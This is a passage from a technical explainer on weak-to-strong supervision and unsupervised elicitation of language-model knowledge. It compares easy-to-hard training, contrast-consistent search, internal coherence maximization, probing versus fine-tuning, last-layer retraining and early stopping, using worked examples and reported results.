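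$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{hard} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. SGR resembles PGR, but its baseline is what the strong model can do unaided, not what a weaker supervisor can do.

The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and math, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. The team used six human measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With eight or ten easy solved examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on every measure. Linear probes and fine-tuning on 160 examples gave broadly similar results, although fine-tuning transferred less well on the word problems.

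SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, prompts with 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while prompts with 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

Even so, easy labels can be the better choice. When hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy questions usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Training on easy labels also gave higher accuracy on the college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

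Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out a representation of truth that works at any level of difficulty. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a representation of what an expert would answer, because experts had already answered all the test questions. The two would differ on questions that experts get wrong. The models may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

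A later study was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty for models instead of people. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six datasets and fitted an equation from educational testing,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. They divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 chat models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Models generalized best to neighbouring levels. When the gap was wide, they sometimes did worse than without any fine-tuning.

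The two studies may be compatible. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlated little or not at all with difficulty for models. Questions that people find easy can therefore include many that are hard for models, so they may cover the range of difficulty that a model needs. For weak supervision, human difficulty determines which labels people can get right, but it is worth checking that the easy set also covers the range of difficulty for the model. The chat models that Kordi and colleagues used had also already been through instruction training, which may have left less ability for easy examples to bring out.

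The best difficulty also depends on the number of labels. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the error into two parts. One comes from the mismatch between training and test questions, which is large when the training questions are too easy. The other grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{pretrained})}{n}}$$

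where n is the number of examples and the KL divergence measures how far training moves the model from its pretrained state. Hard questions may require a larger move, which a small training set can't support. The best difficulty therefore rises with the number of labels and with the strength of the pretrained model.

### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

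1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Run both versions through the frozen model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the probe could simply detect which word was added.
4. Train a linear probe to give the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.

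For each question, the loss is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving 0.5 to both, which favors neither answer. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For "Are cats mammals?", four possible probes would score as follows.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Probability of "yes" |
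|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first and last probes have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end with the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation uses one bit of information from the labels.

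Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Zero-shot prompting, adjusted to give each answer equally often, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. CCS also remained accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, these prompts lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%.

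Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis on the differences between the "Yes" and "No" vectors. Using the direction of greatest variance gave 70.1% accuracy, only about a point less than CCS. They took this as evidence that truth is a salient feature. The result also suggests that the consistency rule contributes little, and that CCS works when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs.

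### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any concept at all. Let h be any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

If h is 1 when a science answer sounds confident, this probe reaches the lowest possible loss, just as a perfect probe for correctness does.

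A second theorem converts any probe into one for any other feature. On each question where the two give different answers, it replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same, provided that its second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. (The original version favours those near 0, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected.)

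These theorems don't show that a linear probe can learn every such feature from real activations. An answer sounds equally confident whether "Yes" or "No" follows it, so a probe using a direction for tone alone would give both versions the same probability and have a high loss. To track tone, the probe needs a direction for whether the added word agrees with the tone. The theorems don't show that models have such directions or that training finds them.

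Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, 50%. Principal component analysis, clustering and many of the CCS probes separated the prompts by the added word instead.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, the text gave a character's randomly chosen opinion of each review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. The sentiment was still decodable, since probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, but it was less prominent than the opinion. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only when the text repeated the opinion several times.

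Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion, rather than represent Alice's beliefs. Either explanation would be a problem for a supervisor whose verdict appears in the prompt.

In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice choosing the topic of a text and deliberately answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. The prompt never stated her opinion on the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted Alice's wrong answer. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

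This result is weaker evidence of a failure, because the prompt ended with a statement about which choice Alice picks. A probe for the truth of that statement should track her choice, even when she would pick the wrong topic. The result does show that a model can represent a character's answer clearly enough for CCS to find it, even if the text doesn't give that answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defense of CCS, that so few features behave like truth that people could list them all and identify the right one. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't exclude them.

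Removing the distracting feature is also difficult. The subtraction in CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses a more demanding test than negation. It searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a set of labelled examples D the score

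$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \text{ without example } i\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label yᵢ when its prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50. Without I(D), giving every example the same label could score well.

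The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the current ones.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates, using whichever consistent labels score highest.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and decreases over time.
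5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes revisiting examples that already have labels.

The team then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the resulting labels.

The score does not measure whether the labels are true. Suppose there are 64 science answers, two to each question. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels follow tone and 0.8 when they follow correctness, the log probabilities sum to −6.7 and −14.3. With α = 50, the tone labels score 377 points higher before any penalty for contradictions. Even if they marked both answers correct on all 32 questions, the penalty would be only 64, with each contradictory pair counted twice. The search would also repair those contradictions, perhaps by marking only the more confident-sounding answer as correct.

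*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a general account of such methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and shows that maximizing it means finding the shortest description under the pretrained prior. The approach works when that prior approximates the process that generated the data well.

It often was for the tasks that Wen and colleagues chose. The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3.1 models. For CCS, it reports the accuracy from the best layer.

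| Task | Fine-tuned or prompted with other labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | – |

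People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have taught poorly. Random labels as accurate as ICM's gave worse results, which suggests that ICM's errors fit the model's understanding of the task.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies for a reward model based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, an assistant trained against this reward model matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

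ICM did no better than chance when the wanted concept was a private preference. The team secretly decided to prefer whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, then asked Llama 70B which poem was better. Any model can detect the word "sun", and a few labels might have been enough to teach the rule. But without labels, only the prompt can indicate which concept people want, and nothing in this prompt connected the word with quality.

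A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, suggests that the full search is often unnecessary. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example performed within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On the maths task, repeatedly putting the model's own predictions back into the prompt as examples helped. On both tasks, fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot answers after removing contradictions almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

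Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have leaked information because it grouped answers that had the same correct label. One obviously false answer could then reveal that the others in its group were false.

The unsupervised methods' match with correct labels also depended on the training set being small. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that the match disappeared when the number of examples increased from about 2,000 to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or nothing. Training on more correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which training on its own labels can't do.

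### When another feature is more salient than truth

Most of these successes came from datasets in which no other feature competed strongly with truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on datasets that did have a strong competing feature. Some methods used prompts and others used linear probes, mostly with the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

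In one task, the model had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers changed one feature at a time in a randomly chosen solution, so that the feature carried no information about correctness.

| Added feature | Change to the prompt | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A professor supports one solution's answer | More than 10 points |
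| Punctuation | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

The order would make sense if agreement with an authority is more salient than punctuation or tense. But Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from these drops instead of measuring it beforehand, so that explanation is circular. A professor's opinion is also reasonable evidence about a difficult problem, but it wasn't here because the researchers assigned it at random.

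The second test used political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods still tracked leaning. An 8-billion-parameter model may not encode the facts needed to classify many of these claims as true or false, which would make accuracy even harder to find than leaning. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

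Easy labels didn't solve the problem. The easy-to-hard probe learned from statements comparing two numbers, which are much further from political claims than 8th-grade science is from college science. This made the test harder than Hase and colleagues' test, and closer to a situation where people can check only very simple cases.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task together with correct labels for the easy one, hoping that the easy labels would exclude the wrong concepts. In the second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task. Both remedies helped only partly. For instance, combinations of principal components avoided political leaning on the factual question but not toxicity on the news comments. Normalizing groups of pairs separately,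 as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes, made little difference when the professor's opinion was present.

Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were too confident about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues report that one method, which repeatedly fed the model's own labels back into its prompt, eventually marked all the liberal answers as correct. Users might not notice such a failure without labels to check against.

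The study didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and it used the repeated-prompting method as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. Its results therefore don't show how often a fine-tuned student would follow the professor or political leaning.

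## Choosing how much of the model to train

Fine-tuning can change a pretrained representation as well as draw on it. The choice of weights to train therefore affects which concepts the student can use, and the length of training affects how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies.

| Method | What training changes |
|---|---|
| Probe on frozen features | Only the output layer, or head |
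| Probe, then fine-tuning | The head first, then the whole network |
| Low-rank update (LoRA) | A small correction to each chosen weight matrix |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight from the start |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

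### How fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning usually beats a probe on inputs like the training data, but it can do worse on inputs unlike them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a two-layer linear network,

$$f(x) = v \cdot Bx$$

where the pretrained matrix B turns an input x into a few features and the head v combines them. Suppose gradient descent fits this network to labels yᵢ by least squares. A small step of size η changes the features of any input x by

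$$\Delta B\,x = 2\eta\, v \sum_i r_i\,(x_i \cdot x), \qquad r_i = y_i - v \cdot Bx_i$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. If x is perpendicular to all of them, every dot product is zero and its features stay as they were. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adapts to the changed features. But the same head also has to work on inputs whose features haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

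In an invented example, the evidence that a science answer is correct consists of two numbers, x₁ from familiar topics and x₂ from unfamiliar ones. The correct output is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The pretrained model already represents this combination as a single feature, so the ideal head gives that feature a weight of 1. All the labelled answers are on familiar topics, so x₂ is always 0 in training.

A probe needs a weight v for which 0.6v = 0.6. It therefore learns v = 1, which is also right for unfamiliar topics.

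Full fine-tuning starts here with v = 0 and also adjusts the feature's first coefficient, b, which starts at 0.6. The second coefficient stays at 0.8 because no training input involves x₂. Each small step changes v in proportion to b and b in proportion to v, so b² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.36. Training ends when bv = 0.6, which gives b = 0.90 and v = 0.67. The model now outputs

$$0.6\,x_1 + 0.53\,x_2$$

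The model is perfect on familiar topics but understates the evidence on unfamiliar ones by a third, even though every label was correct and the pretrained feature was perfect.

Stopping earlier would make this worse, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.67, so an earlier stop leaves it further from 1. Starting from the probe's head solves the problem completely, because v is then 1 and the model already fits the labels, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

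Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are perfect and test inputs vary equally in all directions, then throughout fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{\text{test error}} \;\ge\; \frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min\big(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2}$$

Here k is the number of features, w\* is the correct weighting of the inputs, and θ is the largest angle between the space of pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The term φ measures the misalignment between the initial head, v₀, and the correct head, v\*, with φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|. In the example, cos θ is 0.8 and the other quantities are all 1, so the bound is 0.2, and the actual value is 0.27.

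If the pretrained features are imperfect, the guarantee weakens and fine-tuning gains an advantage on familiar inputs. This is because no head can fit the labels exactly while the features are frozen, but fine-tuning can change the features until one does.

The analysis assumes correct labels. With weak labels, the residual rᵢ also contains the supervisor's mistakes, so the same update encodes some of them in the features of similar inputs. A probe can copy mistakes too, but only through features learned in pretraining.

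### The comparison on shifted images

To test the theory on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten others that differed from the training data. They trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They trained another to classify land use in satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

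| Method | Similar inputs, average | Shifted inputs, average | Sketches to other styles | Near-copy of the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. Researchers had built the other two to closely resemble the training data. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning matched or beat both alternatives on all ten, and took about as much compute as fine-tuning alone.

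The theory also predicts that early stopping can't fix full fine-tuning. Even when the team used the shifted test labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%.

Direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs only about 13% further than those of shifted ones, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. As the theory predicts, the features moved less when fine-tuning started from a trained probe, about a twentieth as far.

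Probing's advantage also depends on good pretraining. With a weaker pretrained model on the same animal task, fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted inputs and the probe scored 66%.

### Distortion and forgetting in language models

Burns and colleagues tried training a probe before fine-tuning in their weak-to-strong experiments and got no improvement over plain fine-tuning. Distortion was probably less of a risk than in the image experiments, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and the head for the language tasks started from the unembedding weights for "0" and "1", which may already have been roughly aligned with the task. The second reason doesn't apply to reward modelling, where the head started from the weights for an arbitrary token. Burns and colleagues also didn't fully tune the method, so it might still help when the test inputs differ from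 the training inputs.

LoRA gave no improvement either, at any rank tested. The linear model suggests one reason. In that model, each update to B is v multiplied by a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has rank one. Even a rank limit of one would therefore allow the change that caused the distortion in the science example. A low rank restricts how many directions a change can have, but not how large it is or whether it carries over to other inputs.

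LoRA has a clearer benefit for abilities outside the fine-tuning task. *LoRA Learns and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new material less well but preserved more of the model's performance elsewhere. However, *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets if it is applied to all the layers and has enough capacity for the data.

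The training signal also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from the original ones, measured by KL divergence.

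Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem correctly in a short form 50% of the time and in a long form 1% of the time. Supervised training on long solutions alone could raise the long form to 100%, for a divergence from the pretrained model of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards either form can remove the wrong answers while keeping the two forms in their original proportions, for a divergence of ln(1/0.51), or 0.67. Supervised training could do the same if its examples had the two forms in those proportions.

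This advantage depends on there being several acceptable answers. A yes-or-no classifier has only one correct output for each input, so changing the training signal leaves less room to find a solution that alters the model less. A small change to the model is also not guaranteed to be correct. If the reward comes from a weak supervisor, the rewarded answers closest to the model's original behaviour may be ones the supervisor rewards by mistake. Similarly, preserving features for other tasks, as in Awano and Suzuki's theory, does not ensure that the model learns the right concept for this one.

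### Why fine-tuning can make a concept easier to read

Distortion is a reason to freeze the representation, but fine-tuning can also improve it, even when the labels are flawed. Burns and colleagues added a third method to the comparison of probes and fine-tuning described earlier.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a new probe on correct labels | 78% |
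| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first and last methods. The resulting probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student. Fine-tuning had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the final layer, although the student's head didn't fully use that information.

The equation for feature changes may explain this. Each step moves an input's features along v by an amount that depends on the residuals of similar training inputs. If the labels are mostly right and the mistakes are scattered, the contributions from correct labels add up while many of those from wrong labels cancel, so the final layer gains a direction that separates correct from incorrect inputs. A new head trained on correct labels can then combine this direction with others to undo some of the old head's systematic errors.

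Fine-tuning a deep network can also expose information that a linear probe on the final layer couldn't read. An earlier layer can learn to compute a combination of features, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true", and pass it on in a form that a linear probe can read.

The result is about what the representation contains. The two-step procedure isn't a weak-to-strong method by itself, because its last step uses correct labels, and anyone with a full set of correct labels would do better to fine-tune on them. The procedure is attractive when there are many weak labels and a small set of trusted ones, but the experiment didn't test how small the trusted set could be.

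### Retraining the last layer

Image classifiers show the same pattern when their training labels are correct but correlate with a misleading feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird to varying degrees. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group.

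| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any photographs of waterbirds on land or landbirds over water. It did badly on such photographs, but it could tell the birds apart almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Fine-tuning had kept the features for the birds, but the head gave too much weight to the background.

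To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues use a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the original data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and discard that layer.
3. Collect a small labelled set in which the misleading correlation doesn't hold.
4. Train a new last layer on this set.

The third step should use examples that the network was not trained on, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that these worked significantly better than reusing the training data.

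For the science answers, the trusted set needs the same balance of confident and hesitant answers as the probing set described earlier, so that tone doesn't predict the labels. If the student's two features are correctness and tone, least squares on the trusted set gives correctness a weight of 1 and tone a weight of 0, compared with 0.5 each on the original weak labels.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested last-layer retraining on six image and text datasets. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst-scoring group, reached 90.6% alone, and retraining its last layer didn't improve the result (90%). Across all the datasets, such specialized methods beat ordinary training by at most one or two percentage points once the last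 layer had been retrained. Most of their benefit had therefore come from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones.

The choice of pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. Strong regularization during fine-tuning made little difference on most of the datasets.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a concept that the network has failed to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had an easy digit, 0 or 1, above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on images where the digit didn't match the label. A new classifier trained on the network's features could still identify the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new classifier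 could easily identify the harder picture in all three cases.

One conflict case in a hundred was enough to preserve the features, but those cases were labeled correctly. A supervisor who always judges by tone would mislabel every conflict case, so the pretrained concept would have to survive training without help from the labels. The 78% result from Burns and colleagues is encouraging because their labels contained mistakes, though a small model's mistakes may be harder to learn than a person's.

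### Why training longer can hurt

The reward-modelling experiments showed that a student with a much weaker supervisor can start to copy the supervisor's errors within the first pass over the data, before repetition gives it a chance to memorize examples. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose throughout training when the two models were closer in size.

Stopping training at the peak test score would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, PGR would also have been about 10 points higher than with stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels. Agreement is an imperfect guide because it can keep rising as the student copies more of the weak labels' errors. These gains may be slightly overestimated, because picking the highest of many noisy test scores favours those that are high by chance.

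The earlier two-feature example, with weak labels 0.6y + 0.49z, shows when stopping early should help. If the student starts from zero and trains without a penalty, then after time t it has learned

$$s_t = 0.6\,(1-e^{-\lambda_y t})\,y + 0.49\,(1-e^{-\lambda_z t})\,z$$

Here λ_y and λ_z are the variances of the student's features for the correct label, y, and the unrelated error, z. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

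| Training time | Accuracy if λ_y = 9 and λ_z = 1/9 | Accuracy if λ_y = 1/9 and λ_z = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 52% |
| 5 | 89% | 65% |
| 50 | 78% | 78% |

Both students end up as accurate as their supervisor. The first is more accurate than the supervisor earlier in training, so stopping early helps. The second learns the supervisor's error first and improves only as it later learns the correct concept, so stopping early makes it worse. Early stopping amplifies whatever the representation already favours, so it is useful only if that is the concept we want the student to learn.

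### Stopping in random-feature networks

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that early stopping can produce a gain even without pretraining. Its models are random-feature networks of the kind described earlier, where training adjusts only the output layer, as in a probe.

Early stopping is essential in this setting because the student trains on the supervisor's labels for the entire distribution of inputs, so nothing limits how well it can eventually copy them. The student learns the simpler components of the target first and most of the supervisor's errors later. Medvedev and colleagues also give the general limit mentioned earlier, that the student's error can at best be about the square of the supervisor's.

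Oliveira and Paquette track the student's error throughout training by splitting it into bias and variance. The bias comes from parts of the target that the student hasn't learned or that its supervisor systematically gets wrong, and it falls over time. The variance comes from the random draw of the supervisor's features, and it rises. The student's error starts as large as the target itself and ends equal to the supervisor's, and the best time to stop training is in between.

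A target with several components may have no single stopping time that suits them all. In one of their examples, the target has a large simple component and a tiny complex one. By the time the student has learned the complex component, it has also copied some of the supervisor's error on the simple one. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.001 can then produce a student with an error of 0.00001 at best, instead of the 0.000001 given by squaring the supervisor's error.

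If the supervisor can't represent a component of the target, the student can't recover it, no matter when training stops. When the missing component is the complex one, the best student improves by at most a constant factor. This limit applies to a student without pretraining, whose only information about the missing component comes from the labels.

### Label correction and overtraining

Models with random first layers can't show how features change during training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study this in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using a small convolutional network as the student and a linear one as the supervisor. Each input contains some noise and two signals, which are both easy, both hard, or one of each.

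The linear supervisor can't use the hard signals. It labels inputs correctly if they contain an easy signal, and guesses on the rest. The student can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds of signal, because the supervisor labels those correctly. It can then use the hard signals on inputs where the supervisor was guessing.

With plenty of data, training goes through two phases. In the first, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes any noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some point it gives the correct answer on every training input, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly.

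In the second phase, continued training undoes this. Suppose there are 1,000 mixed inputs with correct labels and 1,000 hard ones, half of them with wrong labels. At the start, the logistic loss gives each example a pull of 0.5, so the total pull towards the hard signal's true meaning is 750, against 250 in the other direction. Once the student has learned the signals, the pull of an example is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

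where m is the score in favour of its label. If m is 5 for the mixed inputs, 2 for the hard ones with correct labels and −2 for those with wrong labels, the totals are 66 and 440. The wrong labels now dominate because the student already fits the correct ones so well, and training starts to weaken the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues prove the first phase but only observe the second. In their simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, and the outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

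- With 75 labels, the student memorized its training set and did no better than the supervisor.
- With 2,000, it also memorized the training set but still overtook the supervisor, so stopping early wasn't necessary.
- With 20,000, its test accuracy quickly became almost perfect and then deteriorated as it fitted the wrong labels.

They also modified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by dimming some digits and surrounding them with noise. The student always trained for 300 passes over the data. It scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the students' scores varied by 1 to 4 points across runs, so the decline after 1,000 labels could be chance.

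More weak labels can therefore require stopping after fewer passes over the data. The most direct way to find the right stopping point is to score checkpoints on a small trusted set. With 400 trusted labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of each score is 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but too large to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. The trusted set should include the kinds of input on which the supervisor is likely to be wrong. A separate set is needed to measure the chosen model's accuracy, because picking the checkpoint with the best score biases that score upward.

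Early stopping limits how many of the supervisor's errors the student fits, but in the linear model it can't prevent training from distorting the pretrained representation. Freezing the representation and training only a probe prevents this distortion, though the probe can still copy the supervisor's errors if it trains for long enough.

### Which method to use

Probes are a sensible first experiment because they are quick to train. Burns and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training with probes alone gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning but showed similar trends, and they first saw the benefits of the confidence loss with probes. Whether to then train more of the model depends on how good the frozen features are, how different future inputs will be from the training data, and whether any trusted labels are available.

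| Situation | Suitable method | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept well, and future inputs will differ from the training data | Probe on frozen features | It scores poorly even with correct labels, while fine-tuning on them does well |
| The frozen features are inadequate, and future inputs will resemble the training data | Full fine-tuning with early stopping | Accuracy on trusted labels falls while agreement with the supervisor rises |
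| The features are good but need adapting, and future inputs will differ | Probe, then fine-tuning | The model loses the probe's accuracy on shifted inputs |
| Many weak labels and a small balanced trusted set | Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a new last layer | The new layer still fails on conflict cases |
| The model must keep its other abilities | LoRA, or reinforcement learning on its own outputs | It can't learn the new task, or its scores on unrelated tasks still fall |

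A low score on shifted inputs could come from distortion or from errors copied from the supervisor. Training a second copy in the same way, on the same inputs but with correct labels, can separate the two. If this copy also does worse than a probe on shifted inputs, distortion is the likely cause, and starting from a trained head may help. If only the copy trained on weak labels does badly, the supervisor's errors are the more likely cause.

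When there are too few correct labels to train a second copy of the model, researchers can instead train only a new last layer on some trusted labels for the shifted inputs and test it on others. If accuracy recovers, the features are still there and the old last layer was using them badly. If it doesn't, training a probe on the original pretrained model with the same trusted labels can show whether fine-tuning damaged the features or the model never had them in a readable form.

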